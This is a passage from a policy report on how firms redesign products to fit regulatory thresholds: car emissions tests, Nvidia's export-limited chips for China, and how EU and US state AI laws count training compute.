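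The light-truck category matters more than any single model in it. Resources estimates that turning a car into a light truck earns about $3,100 in credits, while buyers would pay about $8,900 for all-wheel drive, one of the features that usually comes with the change. Cars fell from about 65% of new vehicle sales in 2011 to 40% in 2022. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago finds that light trucks made up 52% of the market in 2018, compared with the 36% officials had projected, and that the standards saved over a third less fuel than projected, partly for this reason. Cheaper fuel or changing tastes could also have moved buyers toward light trucks, so the shortfall reflects how poorly the rule worked as sales shifted but doesn't show how much of the shift the rule caused.

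In 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, then proposed to count many utility vehicles as cars from the 2028 model year. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September, NHTSA changed the classification and blamed earlier rules for distortions that "induced manufacturers to make design decisions" out of line with demand. The agency was also replacing its predecessors' standards in that document, so it had a reason to stress their faults.

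### Laboratory and road emissions in Europe

The European Union required carmakers to cut the average CO2 emissions of their new cars to 130 grams per kilometre by 2015, with a higher limit for makers of heavier cars. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, puts the intended cut at 18%. Officials judged compliance by a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Carmakers could therefore comply by improving the car or by improving only its test results.

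A more efficient engine lowers emissions both in the laboratory and on the road, while test optimisation lowers only the laboratory figure. Under the old European test, a maker could choose a light version of the car, pump up the tyres and tape over gaps in the bodywork. Some changes lowered emissions on the road but lowered them more in the test. For example, a system that switches off the engine when the car stops saves fuel in traffic, but it saved more in the test, where the car stood still for about a quarter of the time.

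Only road data can separate these effects. Suppose a model's official rating falls by 14%, from 160 to about 138 grams per kilometre. If its road emissions are 10% above the rating both before and after, they also fall by 14%, from 176 to 151. But if the gap grows from 10% to 25%, they fall only to 172, or by about 2%. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the actual gap grew even more, from under 10% for cars sold in 2001 to about 40% for those sold in 2015.

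Reynaert studied the European market from 1998 to 2011 and found that makers cut their official ratings by 14%. They did this by adding new technology and gaming the test, and hardly changed the mix of models they sold or the size of their cars. An earlier version of his paper attributed compliance to new technology and did not mention gaming in its summary of the results.

Reynaert also used a model of buyers' choices and makers' costs, and concluded that the standard missed its emissions target and did not leave society better off. He argues that a more accurate test would have forced makers to fit more expensive technology, and both buyers and makers would have lost more. But the benefits, mainly lower emissions, would have grown enough to justify the policy. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about costs and demand, and the data stop four years before the limit took full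 effect.

Gaming fuel-economy ratings need not hurt car buyers. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, point out that inflated ratings lead some buyers to choose the wrong car, but that gaming is also cheaper than real technology and competition passes part of the saving on in lower prices. They used records of drivers' actual fuel use to document a steep rise in gaming, then simulated its effects on buyers. Buyers gained on balance under a wide range of assumptions, even when they believed the ratings. In a summary of an earlier version, Reynaert and Sallee put the harm from mistaken choices at about a tenth of the benefit from lower prices for many of those assumptions.

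That result covers only buyers. The limit was meant to reduce emissions that affect everyone, and buyers gained partly because they did not pay for the reductions. They therefore had little reason to complain. Makers had a strong reason to continue gaming, since the same summary estimates that a policy like the EU's roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when its rivals are honest.

Test optimisation falls between design substitution and misreporting, because the maker reports the true result of a permitted test but the car on the road may not have changed. Volkswagen clearly misreported its emissions. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that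 harm the lungs.

### Better tests and meters in cars

In 2017 the EU began replacing its laboratory test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and leaves makers less freedom in preparing the car. It also began testing cars on public roads with portable instruments. The road test covers nitrogen oxides and fine particles but not CO2, so it did not address the gap in CO2. In normal driving, diesel cars designed to pass it have emitted much less nitrogen oxide, the pollutant in the Volkswagen case, than the diesels just before them.

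The EU required new cars from 2021 to carry a meter that records their fuel use. In 2024, the European Commission published the first large set of readings, for vehicles first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more CO2 on the road than in the WLTP. The gap under the old test was about 40%, although the two estimates come from different samples of drivers. The improvement may not last, since the International Council on Clean Transportation found in German data that the gap under the new test grew from about 8% for 2018 cars to 14% for 2022 cars.

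The gap was far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol or diesel engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. The Commission found that they emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. The campaign group Transport & Environment later calculated from official meter data that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about 135 grams per kilometre on the road, nearly five times the official average of 28.

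Most of this gap comes from the official formula's assumption about how far people drive on the battery. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on electricity. If the formula assumes that owners drive 80% of the distance on electricity, the official figure is 30 grams. If they actually drive only 30% on electricity, the car emits 105 grams, or 3.5 times as much. The maker has reported nothing false and may have done nothing special for the test. But a large hybrid with an official figure of 30 grams lowers a maker's average almost as much as an electric car does, so the formula gave makers a good reason to build such cars whether or not owners would charge them.

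The meters gave the EU the evidence it needed to correct the formula. Rules adopted in 2023 lower the assumed electric share in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. A hybrid with the same battery and engine then gets a higher official emissions figure, and its maker must sell more electric cars or more efficient ones to stay within the limit.

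## Chips redesigned to meet US export limits

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China based on their measured performance. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with versions for China that met the limits. The record is clearer than for warships or car engines because the rules set exact numbers, Nvidia gave its reasons, and it sold the unrestricted versions elsewhere.

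A chip's value for AI depends on how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it reads its own memory (memory bandwidth) and how fast it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). Interconnect bandwidth matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange intermediate results. US regulators have capped different combinations of these speeds at different times.

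### Two conditions in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in 2022. From October of that year, a company needed a licence to send China a chip with both an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a processing score of at least 4,800. Officials would normally refuse the licence. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. Data passing between the chip and its memory did not count toward the 600 GB/s.

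Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s, and the regulators had evidently set both limits to cover the chip.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by falling below either one. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s and its arithmetic speed and memory unchanged. The rule also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to go faster, and Nvidia said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". In 2023 Nvidia made the H800 by cutting the interconnect of its newer H100 from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, but was legal to sell.

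The slower interconnect delays large training runs, because the chips spend more time waiting for each other's results, but it does not affect jobs that fit on a single chip. Press estimates in 2023 put the delay at 10% to 30% on some AI tasks.

### Processing performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In the bureau's judgement, the redesign had defeated the rule's purpose. The National Law Review (2023) noted that the new rule no longer used interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. According to longform.social, a blog that went through Nvidia's annual report, the new rule covered the A800, the H800 and several other chips.

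The new test used two quantities. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is close to the old score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. A chip that handles several lengths of number gets the highest score it can reach. The second quantity, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. For the A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres,

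TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

performance density = 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

The rule set these lines for chips meant for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | The same |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for a decision |
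| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | The same |

The limit on performance density was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a few large ones. Nvidia's L4, for example, has a TPP of only about 1,940, so a TPP limit of 4,800 alone would not have restricted it, even though three L4s have more processing power than an A100. But the L4 has an area of just 294 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.6, above the density limit.

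### How close the H20 came

Nvidia's next main chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.91

The chip's TPP was 1.3% below the limit of 2,400, and its density was 9% below the limit of 3.2, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. In its annual report for that year, Nvidia similarly described its new products for China as requiring no licence or advance notice.

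The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. The rule counts the whole area, including the disabled parts, which keeps the chip's performance density low. The same performance in less than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit of 3.2. At the H100's density, it would need only about 122 square millimetres. Chip makers often disable faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest, but disabling 85% of the arithmetic capacity on a chip this size makes little sense except as a way to meet the rule.

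Two smaller Nvidia chips for China were just under other thresholds. The L20, with a TPP of about 1,910, had a density 2% below the 3.2 threshold, and the L2's TPP was 3.5% below the 1,600 threshold. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that at about 5,300, so the company made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. There are too few products to fit a curve to the distribution, as Ito and Sallee did for Japanese cars, but four new chips just under four different thresholds are unlikely to be a coincidence.

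Nvidia gave up far more this time than in 2022. The H800 had kept all of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed, but the H20 kept only 15%. Much of the H20's redesign was therefore genuine compliance with a limit on arithmetic. The substitution was in the speeds that the rule had stopped measuring or had never measured.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
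|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

Interconnect bandwidth returned to 900 GB/s as soon as the cap on it ended. Memory bandwidth, which neither rule had capped, rose above the H100's.

### Why memory bandwidth matters for running models

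A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all of the model's active parameters from memory. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, the chip reads 70 gigabytes to write one token for one user. Although the H20 was redesigned to meet the export limits, it is the fastest of three Nvidia chips at this task, writing at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100 and 29 for the A100. At two operations per parameter, 57 tokens a second require about 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3% of what the H20 can do with 8-bit numbers.

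The H20's advantage shrinks when a data centre serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them but must do separate arithmetic for each. By the same simple count, which ignores the memory that each user's text takes up, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. The H100 is also much faster at reading long prompts and at pretraining, because both tasks allow it to process many tokens together.

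Whether the H20 defeated the rule depends on the rule's purpose. The Bureau wrote that it had revised the limits to ensure control of chips for AI training, and the H20 is weak for training. But in the same document, the Bureau also expressed concern about China deploying advanced models. Reasoning models have since made inference more valuable, and reinforcement learning has blurred the line between training and inference, because a model in that stage of training generates huge numbers of trial answers.

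### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and still enable AI in China, she would control it the very next day. The H20 was not controlled until sixteen months later, under a new administration. Nvidia (2025) reported that the government told it on 9 April 2025 that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence. The company had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. According to Nvidia's disclosure at the time, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, which were the features the H20's design relied on.

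Three months later, the administration reversed the policy and told Nvidia it could resume sales (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It granted licences in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 under them, partly because Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and its rival AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra.

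The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The 2023 thresholds still determined which chips needed a licence. But officials would now decide case by case on exports from the United States to China, instead of normally refusing them, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a statement by Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, who argued that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

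*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre company Introl, gives the H200's TPP as 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's, and that of AMD's MI325X as 20,800. The MI325X is only 1% under the limit, closer than the H20 was to its own, but AMD had not redesigned it. The chip was already on sale when the Bureau wrote the rule, which names it as an example, so the regulators fitted the limit to the chip. The narrow gap is therefore not evidence of redesign, as it might be if the limit had come first.

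The 2026 rule also makes it much harder to sell a version designed for China. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must explain any change in its specifications since launch. For each model, the total processing performance shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to guard against misreporting.

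Few chips have shipped under the new policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. In July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then China's government was also limiting shipments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August with Chinese import licences, and that most of each buyer's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

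In November a committee of Congress published the licence records, which show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. But the entries read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the four Chinese companies the committee singled out are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. Nvidia's November forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026) reports that in early December it was still in dispute who should decide on licences.

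### Did the rules slow Chinese developers?

People who think the limits failed usually point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that matched leading American models of the time on many benchmarks. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. New sales of the H800 to China became unlawful in October 2023, so any that DeepSeek bought legally from Nvidia were bought while the 2022 rule still allowed them. The model is therefore strong evidence that the 2022 rule failed, but little evidence about whether the 2023 rule did.

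DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the slow interconnect. They fitted each machine with eight fast network cards, and during training they avoided splitting individual layers of the model across chips, a common method that needs constant communication. They limited how many machines each token's data could be sent to. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15%) to manage the traffic, though a team with H100s would have needed some for this too. The cap on interconnect took up engineering time and slowed training somewhat, but DeepSeek still trained a leading model.

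The case that the rules did slow China rests more on the quantity of chips available. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The 2023 rule made the shortage worse. Even if each chip worked as efficiently, a developer would need about 13,700 H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, plus extra electricity and networking.

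Critics reply that Chinese developers became more efficient because chips were scarce, and that the scarcity gave Chinese chip makers a protected market. The claim about a protected market has better support. James judged in August 2026 that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the domestic market. The claim about efficiency is hard to test, since efficient training saves money whether or not chips are scarce, and American companies were pursuing it too.

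Nobody can cleanly isolate the effect of the performance limits, because in October 2022 the United States also restricted the equipment China needs to make its own advanced chips. A shortage of computing power in China could come from either measure. Chinese companies also had lawful alternatives to redesigned chips. The Bureau noted in 2023 that some were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, which lets a developer train on an H100 without importing one. Smugglers evaded the limits by misreporting rather than redesign, sending restricted chips to China under false papers.

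## What AI laws count as training compute

Nvidia could design the H20 to fit the export limits because regulators had stated exactly which speeds counted. Laws on AI models also define what counts. If a law counts only pretraining, a developer can stay under the threshold by moving work into reinforcement learning. If it counts every stage of training, that shift doesn't help, but the developer can still use more compute for each answer the model gives. A law's wording is therefore evidence of which redesigns lawmakers expected.

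### The European Union's cumulative count

Under the EU rule, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the count is cumulative, splitting training into stages does not lower it. Six runs of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's saved model, total 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold.

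The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require providers to count all the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. Developers use a lot of inference to generate this data, and a count limited to training runs would miss that compute. Developers can also merge several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. If "cumulative" has its ordinary meaning, the compute used to train each of them counts towards the merged model's total, so merging four models trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations each would give 1.2 × 10²⁵.

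Once a model meets the threshold, or its provider expects it to, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notification includes the compute estimate and the method behind it. The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10²³, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It had proposed 10²² but raised the figure after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

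The cumulative rule is a problem for companies that adapt somebody else's model, because even a slightly adjusted version of a very large model has a very large compute total. The guidelines therefore use a separate test for these companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It then only has to document its changes.

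Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so another company could use up to a third of that, 1.27 × 10²⁵, to improve it without becoming a provider. A company that used the same amount to train a new model would exceed the systemic-risk line. This gap had little practical importance in 2024, when fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute by Heim and Koessler's figures, but it matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how to treat a series of modifications, such as two that each use 20% of the original compute. The guidelines do not explicitly address this case, according to HumanXAI (2026), which describes a tool for tracking such compute. That is a weak source for a legal question, but the question matters because a company could easily split a modification in two.

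Two other provisions make it less useful to stay just below 10²⁵. First, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Second, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops. The Commission does this by delegated act, without lawmakers having to reopen the AI Act, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. A developer that redesigned a model to stay under the current threshold could find that the threshold had changed by the time the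 model was ready.

### The American line at 10²⁶

The 10²⁶ figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that many operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but states have since copied the number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's.

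California was first, with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can do some of the arithmetic for AI on integers (whole numbers), so developers could easily have lowered their total if the law counted only floating-point operations. The count also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly to avoid repeated recounting, but California accepted the recounting so that later training would not be left out. Later training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

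The duties depend on the size of the company as well as the model. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases the model, with details such as its intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But a start-up with billions of dollars of investment and little revenue would have only the lighter duties.

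These duties give developers little reason to redesign a model. The release report can go in the documentation that companies already publish with their models, and the legislature noted in the law that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about 70 times that amount, by Heim and Koessler's figures. A company might still want to avoid the publicity or the legal risk, but few would accept a noticeably worse model to escape these duties.

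SB 53 is least clear about models that more than one company has trained. A model's total includes the original run and later modifications, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it, and an unrelated company trains it further with another 8 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model, but neither company appears to be a frontier developer.

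New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy California's method of counting compute and its revenue threshold. Both also define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase that does not appear in California's list of definitions. Companies that planned such a division together could therefore count as one developer in New York and Illinois. The clause would not apply if the second company simply downloaded the first one's model.

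The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, stated that a model's original developer is not responsible for a version that an unaffiliated person creates, and that this person counts as a frontier developer if they meet the definition. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains neither provision. It also omits California's phrase about the compute that "the person has used", so it leaves open whether someone who modifies a model must count the compute from the earlier training run.

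The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a company cannot avoid it by training a model elsewhere and offering it in New York. Parts of the Illinois law begin on the same day, but large developers do not have to publish frameworks or undergo annual independent audits until 2028. The audits only partly guard against misreporting, because only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, and a company that falsely claimed to be under 10²⁶ operations would not have one.

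### Distillation in New York's drafts

New York's legislators at first tried to cover distillation too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or any model that a developer produced by distilling one of those, however little the distillation cost.

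This draft also directed courts to disregard the formal separation between affiliated companies if the companies had arranged it "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the separation would frustrate enforcement. Fines could reach 5% of the compute cost of the developer's frontier models, or 15% for repeat violations. Because the developer reported that cost itself, it would have had a reason to understate the figure.

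The version the legislature passed in June, also printed by the New York State Senate, was narrower. It covered a distilled model only if that model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million, and it dropped the clause on corporate structure. At the price Heim and Koessler gave for 2024, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations and $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶. The $100 million test was therefore harder to meet than the compute threshold beside it, and would have exempted larger and larger models as compute became cheaper.

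The bill also calculated cost from "the final training run" alone. Lawmakers may have reasonably wanted to leave out experiments and failed attempts, but a developer that trained in several stages could have argued that only the last and cheapest stage was the final run. The definition of distillation covered only "supervised" methods that use a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. It would have excluded a model as large as the one that trained it, and probably also a model trained by reinforcement learning with a larger model grading its answers.

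Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the first version and adopted California's definitions. It has no cost test and no distillation clause, so the legislature removed its rule against this form of substitution before the rule took effect. Agreement with California may have been the main aim. Hochul's objection was general, so it does not show that anyone judged the distillation clause unworkable.

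### A proposed ceiling at 10²⁴

All of these laws set triggers. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement with a ceiling. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship with the institute, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10²² FLOP and obtain approval and oversight for them.

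The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one, and training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as it allows. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run at the ceiling would cost about $700,000 and one at the monitoring threshold about $7,000. A single A100 running at its rated speed would reach the monitoring threshold in a year. The proposal therefore lacks one advantage Heim and Koessler saw in a high threshold, the exemption of universities and small firms.

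The separate limit on post-training restricts a redesign that a simple ceiling would allow. Without this limit, a developer could use the whole allowance to improve one of the many existing models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations. The limit cuts the compute available for that to a tenth of the allowance.

| Rule and status | Line (FLOP) | What counts | Who is covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
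| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ | Cumulative training compute, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | Providers of general-purpose models | Notification, risk evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10²⁶ | Compute used in training | Developers | Reports to the federal government |
| California SB 53, in force | 10²⁶ | Original run and later modifications | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Release and incident reports; safety framework for large developers |
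| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports and a registration duty |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California | Similar to New York, plus annual audits |
| MIRI proposal, not adopted | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ | Training runs, with post-training also limited separately | Developers under the agreement | Approval and oversight above 10²²; prohibition above 10²³ for post-training and 10²⁴ for training |

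A vague definition of training compute would matter much more under MIRI's ceiling than it does in California, because MIRI's ceiling would prohibit training runs above the limit, while California only requires developers to do some paperwork for them.

### Three hypothetical models

Three invented models show how the definitions work. The first, a staged model, takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 2.5 × 10²⁵ for further training on chosen text and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, or 1.15 × 10²⁶ in total. The second, a distilled model, takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on examples written by a teacher model. Training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and generating the examples took another 10²⁴. The third, an inference-heavy model, takes only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer.

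| Rule | Staged model | Distilled model | Heavy-inference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over the line | Depends on whether the teacher's training counts | Under the line, but the Commission could designate it |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over | Probably under | Under |
| RAISE bill as passed in 2025 | Exempt, at a cost of about $80 million | Exempt, at about $2.8 million | Under |
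| MIRI proposal | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The staged model passes the EU threshold a sixth of the way through pretraining. It passes the American threshold only halfway through reinforcement learning, so whether it exceeds that threshold depends on the rule on later training. It is unclear how much of the reinforcement learning compute counts, because much of it goes into generating trial answers and only part into adjusting the parameters. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers both.

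For the distilled model, the student's training and the teacher's examples come to 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold. Including the teacher's own training raises the total to 2.05 × 10²⁶, about 20 times the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, provides some support for the larger total. According to this summary, the guidelines count the original model's compute when someone distils it or compresses it by storing its parameters less precisely. But that passage concerns the test for a general-purpose model, which the student would pass on its own compute anyway. Applying the same count to systemic risk would be consistent, but difficult when the teacher belongs to another company that has not published its training compute.

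The state laws cover modifications to "a preceding foundation model". A student model that starts with random parameters and learns from a teacher model's answers is a new model, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count. But a developer can also make a small model by removing parts of a large one and retraining the rest on the large one's outputs. That looks like a modification, so the large model's training would count and the total would exceed 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Two small models of equal ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold because of how their developers set the starting parameters.

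The heavy-inference model is the simplest case. If it has 50 billion active parameters, each answer takes about 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁵ = 10¹⁶ operations. After 800 million answers, it has used as much compute for inference as it did for training, and none of the rules count this inference compute. MIRI's ceiling prohibits the model only because of its training. Under the proposal's three thresholds alone, a version trained with 8 × 10²³ operations would be lawful with approval, however long it reasoned.

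### Compute that no rule counts

*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 survey, found no regime that attaches duties to inference, but it compared only the EU AI Act, the revoked executive order and an emerging British code of practice with no statutory force. The three state laws it left out support the same conclusion, because their definitions list forms of training but nothing that happens when people use the finished model.

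Of these laws, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act came closest to addressing the compute used to run a model. One clause would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by running it with "increased computational resources". The 2026 amendment removed that clause. SB 53 still requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, which could include running them with far more compute than customers get. That duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The RAISE clause would also have covered some smaller models, but only those distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Neither provision would cover any other small model that gained its ability from inference.

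The survey also lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a very capable model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of inference. Cumulative counting is a reasonable answer to the first three, because each builds on an earlier training run that a regulator can add to the total, at least when the same company did both. It doesn't address heavy inference, because there is no earlier training run to add.

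The boundary between training and use is also becoming harder to draw. Suppose a company's model answers customers' questions, and the company later trains a new model on the best answers. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the company generated these answers to serve customers and would have done so anyway. Counting that compute could turn much of the company's ordinary business into training compute, while excluding it would let a developer collect training examples through its product without adding to its total. The state definitions do not mention synthetic data.

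The definitions also do not appear to cover the experiments that developers run to find better training methods, since those runs do not produce the model in question. A developer could use 10²⁶ operations for research and then apply the results to train a strong model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The EU's power to designate models is the only provision in these laws that could bring the heavy-inference model under the stricter duties. But no presumption applies below 10²⁵ FLOP, so someone would first have to evaluate the model and show that it matched the most advanced ones. The result could depend on how much inference compute the evaluators allowed it.

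## Experiments on trading training compute for inference compute

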